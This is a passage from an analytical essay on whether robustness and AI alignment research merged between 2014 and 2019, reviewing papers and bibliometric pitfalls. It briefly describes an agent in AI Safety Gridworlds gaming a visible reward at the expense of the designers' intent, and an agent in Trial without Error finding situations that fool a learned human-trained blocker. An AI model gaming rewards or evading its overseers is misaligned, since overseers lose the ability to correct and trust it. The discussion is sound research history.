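*AI Safety Gridworlds*, from a team at DeepMind in late 2017, tests for both kinds of problem in eight small environments, each a grid of squares. Four test specification, meaning whether the reward matches what the designer wanted, and four test robustness, including safe exploration and distributional shift.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environments, gives the scores for one of the specification tests. A box blocks the agent's direct path to a goal. If the agent pushes the box straight ahead, the box gets stuck in a corner and the agent earns a reward of 45. If it takes a slightly longer route and pushes the box aside, it earns 43. A hidden score, which measures what the designers really wanted, is 35 for the direct route and 43 for the detour. An agent that learns only from the visible reward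 will therefore settle on the worse behaviour. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), the gap between the visible and hidden scores defines a specification problem.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* cites Bostrom, Russell and Stephen Hawking in its introduction as public figures who had called for safety research. It then cites MIRI's agenda, the agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, a later MIRI paper and *Concrete Problems* as attempts to turn those concerns into technical problems. It describes some of its own problems as long-term ones that might matter little until people build powerful general systems. The paper thus places itself in the alignment tradition, even though half of its tests come under the heading of robustness.

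Safe reinforcement learning researchers later adopted the environments. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them first among its benchmarks and describes them as a way to evaluate safe reinforcement learning algorithms, without mentioning the specification problems in that description. It also says all the grids are ten by ten, although the one with the box is six by six. The omission and the error suggest that the review used the original fairly lightly. The review came too late to count as evidence about 2014 to 2019, but it is one of the few clear cases of reliability researchers taking something from alignment researchers.

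### Four candidates for joint papers

Four papers from 2017 to 2019 look like joint work between reliability and alignment because they cover topics from both fields. Judging by what their authors had published before, only two of them actually brought together researchers from both.

*Trial without Error* (2017), by William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans, proposes an answer from alignment to a problem from safe reinforcement learning. The problem is how to train an agent without a single catastrophic mistake. In the proposed method, a person watches the agent play Atari games and blocks any disastrous action, and a second system learns from these interventions to do the blocking itself.

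Amodei and colleagues had described almost this scheme the year before, under safe exploration. They also warned that the agent might need to take more actions than a person could check. Saunders and his co-authors found that the scheme prevented every catastrophe when catastrophes were easy to recognise, but only some of them when they were harder. In the harder case, the agent found situations that fooled the learned blocker, which is another case of the adversarial-example problem. The team also estimated that more complicated environments would require an impractical amount of human labour.

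*Trial without Error* combines ideas from three literatures, but its authors did not come from three fields. Evans and Stuhlmüller had worked on inferring human preferences, and Amodei and colleagues cite one of their papers as part of the futurist community's work. The paper is therefore better evidence of borrowing than of merging. Reliability researchers eventually noticed it, and *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024), a control paper, lists it beside several papers on shields. An analyst who classified papers by their later citations might well have called *Trial without Error* a safe reinforcement learning paper.

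*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) is the best candidate for a joint paper. Its authors are Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson, Paul Christiano and Ian Goodfellow. Carlini and Goodfellow were leading researchers on adversarial attacks. Christiano and Brown had both worked on a 2017 paper about training agents from human preferences, which became a landmark of alignment research. Christiano was at OpenAI, and most of the others were at Google Brain.

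They proposed a contest in which defenders submit a classifier that must tell birds from bicycles and may decline to answer when unsure. Attackers win if they find any image that people clearly see as a bird or a bicycle but that the classifier confidently gets wrong. The contest drops the usual limit on how far an attacker may alter an image.

The joint paper's test answers the complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* about unrealistic rules, and Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. It also suits an alignment researcher who wants assurance that a system will never make a certain kind of mistake. The two sides wanted the same test for different reasons. Goodfellow had been discussing safety with Christiano's co-authors since at least 2016, about two years before the joint paper.

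Brown's other work suggests movement in the opposite direction from recruitment. In 2017 he and Dan Mané, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, published *Adversarial Patch* with Gilmer and others at Google Brain. It presents a sticker that makes a classifier label almost any scene a toaster. An analyst would class Brown and Mané as alignment researchers by their earlier papers, but this was an ordinary robustness paper. A merger would produce such movement, though this example involves two colleagues at one company.

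*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Jonathan Uesato and eight colleagues at DeepMind, is about testing AI agents for rare disasters. If a self-driving agent crashes on average once in 100,000 trips, a test of 100,000 random trips has about a 37% chance of finding no crashes. Uesato and his colleagues trained a second system to pick the situations where failure is most likely, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often. They then corrected for having picked hard cases, so that the estimated crash rate remained accurate. Their method found failures far faster than random testing in simulated driving and in a simulated humanoid.

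The paper is motivated by applications such as driving, where a failure could be catastrophic. The team included Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Pushmeet Kohli, who also worked on verifying neural networks, and specialists in reinforcement learning. The collaboration was therefore among robustness, verification and reinforcement learning researchers. Its main tie to alignment seems to be that *AI Safety Gridworlds* was also written at DeepMind.

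*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is by Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, all at OpenAI. Achiam was the first author of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), and Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems*. The 2019 paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Its authors argued that constraints should be the standard way to formulate safe exploration. In their tests, CPO violated its constraints more than simpler methods did.

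They start from the example of robots that must not hurt people while learning, and they expect that developers will eventually train agents in the real world because simulations can't capture human behaviour well enough. The topic and the mathematics come from safe reinforcement learning. The view that the problem will grow as systems become more capable comes from alignment, as does, probably, the decision to spend a laboratory's time on it.

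It also looks like recruitment. Achiam was at Berkeley when he published CPO and at OpenAI by 2019, and his CPO co-authors are not on the paper. But he was still working on the same subject, so his change of sector did not take him into a new field.

All four candidates came from the same few employers: OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind and, for Evans, the Future of Humanity Institute. The fields may have met at these laboratories, or it may only be that well-known papers tend to come from well-known places. The Berkeley paper by Sadigh, Dragan and others suggests that a search of less famous work would find more candidates.

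### Who organised the shared workshops

Several people from these bylines helped organise the early workshops. Steinhardt and his doctoral supervisor, Percy Liang, were among the organisers of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild in 2016. Amodei and colleagues cite a verification paper from that workshop, on repairing a trained model so that it has certain safety properties. The workshop seems to have brought this work to the attention of alignment researchers. But Steinhardt was both a workshop organiser and one of Amodei's co-authors, so he may already have known the paper.

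The organisers of SafeAI, the workshop at AAAI in 2019, were more varied. They included Xiaowei Huang, who worked on verifying neural networks; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge; José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studied how to measure intelligence; and people from industrial safety engineering. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a paper at the workshop by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists Bostrom, *Concrete Problems* and *AI Safety Gridworlds* among the landmarks of the field. It also cites work on safe exploration by members of Berkenkamp's team and a survey of software verification.

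A merger would produce a mixed reference list like this one, but two of the paper's four authors organised the workshop. The workshop's other papers would be a better test. If a verification researcher who attended had begun to cite alignment work by 2020, the workshop might have had an effect.

Victoria Krakovna and Jonathan Uesato helped to organise the SafeML workshop at ICLR in the same year. The workshop was built on DeepMind's three headings. Krakovna co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*, helped to found the Future of Life Institute, and appears in the acknowledgements of *Concrete Problems*. Uesato was first author on *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. The organisers therefore included both an alignment researcher and a robustness researcher, but the two already worked for DeepMind.

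## What errors can create or hide a merger in such studies?

A person can check four reference lists by hand, but a study of thousands of papers has to rely on search rules and databases. Many of the errors these introduce are systematic, so a larger sample doesn't cancel them out. Some create false ties between reliability and alignment research, while others hide real ones.

### A corpus drawn up by one side

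Riedel and Deibel included reliability papers mainly when concern about advanced AI seemed to have motivated them, which exaggerates the ties between the fields. A list made by reliability researchers might also exaggerate those ties. If they searched machine-learning conferences, they would find the alignment papers written for that audience, which are the most likely to cite machine learning, and miss MIRI's technical reports and most forum posts.

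Searching by citation has a similar effect. Analysts often begin with a few well-known papers and add the papers that cite them or that they cite. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collects papers this way to compare published results, which is a sensible use. In a study of ties between fields, however, the search partly guarantees the finding. Suppose 2,000 robustness papers appeared between 2014 and 2019, and 100 of them cited an alignment paper on the starting list. A first round that followed those citations would find the 100 and miss the other 1,900. Every robustness paper in the corpus would then have a tie to alignment, although only 5% of all the robustness papers did.

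A study of citations should therefore choose its papers by venue and text. Reliability researchers could list the reliability papers, and alignment researchers could list the alignment papers. Repeating the analysis on separate corpora, one compiled by each side alone, would also help. If the results differed a lot, that would mean they depended heavily on the choice of papers.

### Words that changed their meaning

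In language processing, "alignment" has long meant matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) surveyed the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Annotators read the titles and abstracts of 790 candidate papers and found that 497 focused on alignment, so more than a third were about something else. That share would probably have been much higher in 2014, when few people in the field used the word in its newer sense.

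A search can return the same number of papers each year while their content changes. If "alignment" matched 200 papers in both 2014 and 2019, but the share about aligning AI with people's intentions rose from 5% to 60%, the relevant literature would have grown from 10 papers to 120. Some early alignment writers used "friendly AI" or "the control problem" instead, so the same search would miss their work and date the first contacts between the fields too late.

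"Safety" and "robustness" are broader still, and some topics have no usable search term, as Juric and colleagues found with verification. The best check is to read a random sample of the results from each year and estimate how many are relevant, because a single estimate for the whole period could hide a bad year. The list of search terms should also include the names that people used at the time.

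### Labels applied in hindsight

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) gives examples of work in each of Kirchner and colleagues' five clusters, listing safe reinforcement learning and adversarial training under agent alignment, and adversarial training again under tool alignment. That grouping may be reasonable for 2024, but in 2017 Mądry and colleagues justified adversarial training on security grounds. If an analyst relabelled their paper as alignment research, each of its references to other robustness work would become a citation from alignment to reliability, and the fields would appear to have merged years too early because of a label applied later.

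Choosing famous papers also introduces hindsight. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts from four papers that its authors considered canonical and that had over 1,000 citations each. Only one dates from before 2020, the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that Christiano and Brown worked on. Such a list suits a study of the field's present values, but in a study of 2014 to 2019 it would favour the alignment papers that many other researchers later took up and leave out those that few people outside the field ever read.

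A fairer label would use only the paper's text, its references and its authors' earlier work, since these were known when it appeared. Labelers shouldn't see citation counts. They could then label the same papers again by today's definitions, and the difference between the two results would measure the effect of hindsight.

### Forum posts and workshop papers missing from indexes

Many citation databases link papers through the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code publishers register for each paper. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)*, found that about 260,000 of the 320,000 open-access conference papers in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, had no DOI. An index that relied on DOIs would miss the references in four-fifths of these papers. ICML and ICLR, which published a good deal of robustness research in these years, don't register DOIs.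 The preprint server arXiv began issuing DOIs in 2022, including for older papers, so an index can recover some of these papers as preprints.

References also disappear when the cited work isn't in the database. Borrego and Urbano's *OpenAlex* (2025) found that OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, drops such references altogether, while the commercial databases Scopus and Web of Science keep them as secondary entries. In one article they checked, OpenAlex listed five of nine references. Some references are missing by mistake, even though the database includes the cited work. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found that OpenAlex had indexed 39% of the works missing from the reference lists in its sample.

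Leaving forum posts out of the data can hide a merger or create the appearance of one. If a safe reinforcement learning paper cited a forum post on corrigibility, the citation would be lost, and reliability researchers would seem to ignore alignment more than they did. But the forum posts also include much of the alignment research least tied to machine learning, so omitting them makes the two fields look more connected than they were. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

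Adding forum posts creates a problem with dates. According to the EA Forum page *AI Alignment Forum*, the Alignment Forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched officially on 29 October. Yet *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a post by Kirchner and colleagues, reports growth from 2012 to 2022 across the Forum and arXiv. Any posts from before 2018 must have come from older sites, and the early record is selective if the people who moved them chose those that still seemed important.

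Analysts often exclude workshop papers on purpose. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) had to collect even the main ICLR conference papers for 2014 to 2016 from archived web pages, and it left out all ICLR workshop papers. The same rule would remove the papers from the SafeML workshop in 2019. A similar study of ICML could miss the verification paper that Amodei and colleagues cited from the Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop.

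An analyst could collect the programmes of the few safety workshops by hand and use software to read the references from the PDFs. Koloveas and colleagues extracted about 1.05 million references from 59,663 papers this way, but they could match only 49% of them to entries in DBLP. For forum posts, an analyst could treat links as citations. Adding a link takes less effort than adding a formal reference, so it would be better to report the two separately.

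### Preprints counted twice

Most machine-learning papers now exist in at least two versions. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* reports that between 79% and 84% of papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML from 2022 to 2024 also had an arXiv identifier. The share was probably lower in 2014, but an analyst who doesn't match these versions could still count a large part of the literature twice.

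Double counting is mainly a problem when it affects some kinds of paper more than others. Suppose a corpus has 20 joint papers, all with preprints, and 80 single-field papers, half with preprints. Counting every version would give 40 joint records and 120 others, raising the joint share from 20% to 25%. The share would fall instead if joint papers were less likely to have preprints. Conference papers that authors later expand for a journal cause the same problem, as *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) points out.

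Duplicate records also split an article's citations. Borrego and Urbano found two OpenAlex records for one article in *Nature*, with 66,550 citations on one and 3,729 on the other. An analyst who kept only the second record could mistake a landmark paper for a minor one.

Records with nearly the same title and authors can be combined and dated by the first version, but the result depends on the matching rule. Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*, matched DBLP to OpenAlex by requiring the same year, the same order of surnames and titles that differed by no more than 25%. This uniquely matched 3.72 million of 7.03 million papers, or 53%. A December preprint and its conference version from the following May would not match, because the years differ. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) allowed a difference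 of two years. Even that rule would not join the two versions of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a magazine in 2022. Using the later date would remove the paper from the 2014 to 2019 period.

### Different authors with the same name

When a database merges two people with the same name, it creates a bridge author who never existed. Porter (2026) explains in *What It Costs to Trust a Source* that this mistake is hard to spot because the merged profile looks like the record of a productive person who changed fields. Extreme cases are easier to notice. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that OpenAlex credited one "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, or one a day for 52 years.

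Many older studies identified authors by surname and initials. Kim and Diesner (2015), in *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, tested this method on 30,667 papers from 2012, covering five fields and one interdisciplinary journal. It produced too few separate groups of authors, a largest group that was too big, and paths between authors that were too short, all of which make a network look more unified than it is. On average, more than half of the ten most productive or collaborative authors dropped off the list. Asian names accounted for most of the errors.

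Apparent bridge authors, who link separate groups, are especially likely to be several people with the same name. *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011) assigned authors roles based on how their ties were spread over the groups in a network, then checked those roles against data in which namesakes had been told apart. The roles were correct for 98.0% of apparent authors whose ties stayed within one group, but for only 22.5% of those with few ties scattered over many groups.

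Combining namesakes into one profile would create false ties that look more like recruitment than a merger, because they would all run through a few profiles and would disappear if the analyst deleted those profiles. Xiaowei Huang, the verification researcher who helped organise SafeAI, has a name at risk of this error. If a database credited him with a namesake's papers on preference learning, he would seem to have connected the two fields by himself.

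Splitting one person into several profiles hides ties. Borrego and Urbano found that OpenAlex had three profiles for the Nobel-winning economist Claudia Goldin, whom it offers as an example search. The people most at risk of being split are those who matter most as evidence of recruitment. Kim and Diesner's method, like many others, compared names, co-authors, employers and email addresses. A researcher who left a university robustness group for an alignment team would change co-authors, employer and email address at once, and an algorithm might treat the newcomer as a different person.

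Porter checked OpenAlex and Dimensions, a rival index, against records that 30 institutions had curated. The records confirmed 50.4% of the papers that OpenAlex assigned to the institutions' researchers and 69.6% of those that Dimensions assigned. An unconfirmed assignment isn't necessarily wrong, since an institution's list can be incomplete. Porter works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions, and tested only journal articles. Even so, the figures are too low to trust a list of bridge authors without checking it.

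An analyst needs to check only the authors who seem to connect the fields, perhaps 50 people, against their own publication pages. DBLP is a good place to start because its staff correct errors by hand. Kim's *Evaluating Author Name Disambiguation for Digital Libraries* (2018) found that DBLP's accuracy was competitive with other methods, but that it was weaker at separating people with identical names. To find split profiles, the analyst can instead look up the earlier work of everyone who seems to have started publishing in alignment at a senior level.

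### Papers with very many authors

A large author list can connect fields that rarely work together. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from February 2018, had 26 authors, including Amodei, Steinhardt, Evans, Ó hÉigeartaigh and specialists in computer security. In an unweighted network it creates 325 ties, the same number as 325 separate two-author papers. Newman's weights reduce their combined weight to 13.

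Kim and Diesner dropped papers with 100 or more authors, a limit that would keep this report. A lower limit, such as ten, would remove it but could also remove real joint projects. Weighting the ties and then repeating the calculation without the five largest papers would be safer. The analyst should also decide whether to include policy reports in the corpus, because signing one together is weak evidence that two people share methods.

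### Citations made in passing

Citations made in passing mostly exaggerate ties, as when the two 2017 safe reinforcement learning papers cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* though neither's method depended on it. Studies suggest that such citations are common. Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified the references in 30 physics papers in 1975 and judged about two-fifths of them perfunctory. In *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (2015), Marco Valenzuela, Vu Ha and Oren Etzioni labelled 465 citations in language-processing research and judged that only about 15% used or extended the cited work. The two studies measured different things in small samples, so neither percentage should be applied directly to AI safety.

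Reviewers are another source of weak citations, because some authors will have added references to satisfy them. *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* (2024) collected about 76,000 reviews from NeurIPS and ICLR and extracted the papers that reviewers thought the authors should have cited. These conferences had far more reliability researchers than alignment researchers, so reviewers probably added more reliability references to alignment papers than alignment references to reliability papers.

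People also cite themselves and their friends. Nakajima and colleagues removed citations between papers that shared an author, and citations to work by past co-authors of the citing paper's first or last author. That filter would help separate recruitment from borrowing. If most citations from alignment to reliability disappeared, they came from people who had moved or knew someone in the other field. If most remained, alignment researchers were using results by people they had never worked with.

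The best way to correct for passing citations is to read a sample. Coders could take a random 200 citations between the fields and record whether each citing paper uses, tests or argues with the cited work. That would be enough to estimate the share of citations that matter to within about seven percentage points. Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, automatically marks citations that it classifies as influential. Those marks could extend the exercise to the whole corpus, once the coders have compared them with their own judgements.

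### Later citations and uneven growth

An old paper's position on a citation map can change long after the paper appeared. The 2017 paper on human preferences presented a way to train agents in games and simulated robotics. Researchers began to adapt the approach to language models in 2019, and citations to the paper grew rapidly after 2020. A map drawn now would probably put it among papers on training chatbots, although in 2019 its nearest neighbours were probably in deep reinforcement learning.

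ETO warns that newer articles may switch clusters as citations accumulate. Its 2025 clusters would therefore group papers from 2014 to 2019 partly by later citations, which could create a merger that wasn't apparent at the time or hide one that later broke apart.

Deleting every citing paper published after 2019 and rebuilding the clusters would fix this, but the usual settings could then hide a merger. ETO first clusters only articles that are over four years old and cite at least ten others, or that are over 1,000 days old, cite at least one article and have at least one citation. It then adds each remaining article to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. Applied to data frozen at the end of 2019, this rule would exclude everything published after early April 2017 from the first step. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, *AI Safety Gridworlds* and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*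 could then only join clusters that older papers had defined, and a new cluster combining the fields could hardly form. A study of this period would need a looser rule, even if that made the clusters less stable.

Growth causes a different error. If a small field stays the same size while its neighbour grows, the ties between them change even if researchers keep the same habits. Machine learning was expanding quickly, and *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts 489 submissions to ICLR in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025.

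Suppose field A has 100 papers throughout, while field R grows from 900 to 3,600. Authors in both fields are always nine times as likely to cite a given paper from their own field as one from the other.

| | R has 900 papers | R has 3,600 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A's citations that go to R | 50% | 80% |
| Same, relative to chance | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Share of R's citations that go to A | 1.2% | 0.3% |
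| Same, relative to chance | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The raw shares give the false impression that A is being absorbed into R while R becomes less connected to A. Comparing the shares with chance removes most of the apparent decline in R's connection to A, but not the apparent absorption of A. A's ratio rises and R's stays almost flat, a pattern that borrowing or recruitment would produce. Parallel growth gives flat ratios only if the two fields grow at the same rate.

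A better measure adjusts the split of citations between the fields for the number of papers available in each. At first, A's citations split evenly although R has nine times as many papers, so authors in A favour their own field by a factor of nine. Later, 20% of A's citations go to A and 80% to R, but R has 36 times as many papers, so the factor is still nine (36 × 20/80). The calculation should count only papers that existed when the citing authors were writing. A fall in this factor would be evidence that citing habits had changed.

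### Which database to use for 2014 to 2019

Semantic Scholar looks like the best source of citations for conference papers. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) looked up 60,406 main-track papers from seven AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found 99.3% of them there. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* matched only 77.1% of the submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, but most of the missing ones were rejected papers never posted to arXiv. Neither study tested workshop papers.

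OpenAlex covers far more. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) found OpenAlex records for 98% of 3.08 million preprints from several servers. But a record is of little use for this purpose without its references. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues, 2024), a study done with OpenAlex staff, found no references for 67% of works from 2000 to 2022. Scopus recorded more citations for almost every country, despite holding far fewer works.

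Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024) reported a more reassuring result in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*. They compared the references of 16.8 million publications from 2015 to 2022 that appear in all three databases. OpenAlex held 586 million references for these publications and Scopus 727 million, but the Scopus total includes references to works outside its own index. When they counted only references to indexed works, the average number per publication was comparable. However, they required every publication to have a DOI, which excludes the conference versions of ICML and ICLR papers. Their result is therefore reassuring for fields such as medicine or physics, but it is little evidence about the coverage of robustness research.

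Scopus is also incomplete for conferences. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found 1,965 of 2,088 systems papers there, or 94%, using Google Scholar as the standard. DBLP covers authors and venues well but has no citations. The Alignment Research Dataset is the only one of the five sources designed to collect forum posts, and its maintainers at StampyAI warn that its posts from the LessWrong forum overrepresent writing about doom and existential risk.

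| Source | Main strength | Main gaps for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar | Citations among conference papers and preprints | Coverage of workshops untested |
| OpenAlex | Breadth, including philosophy and policy | Missing references, duplicate records, merged and split authors |
| DBLP | Authors and venues in computer science | No citations, little philosophy, no forum posts |
| Scopus | Keeps references to works it doesn't index | Some conference papers missing, no forum posts |
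| Alignment Research Dataset | Forum posts | Few reliability papers, chosen from the alignment side |

Combining sources works better than choosing one. *A bibliometric analysis of citation diversity in accessibility and HCI research* (2021) took its list of papers from DBLP and their citations from Semantic Scholar, and the same combination would suit reliability and alignment research. Researchers would have to add the forum posts and workshop papers by hand. Scopus would help check how often reliability papers cite reports and web pages, because it keeps the references that OpenAlex discards.
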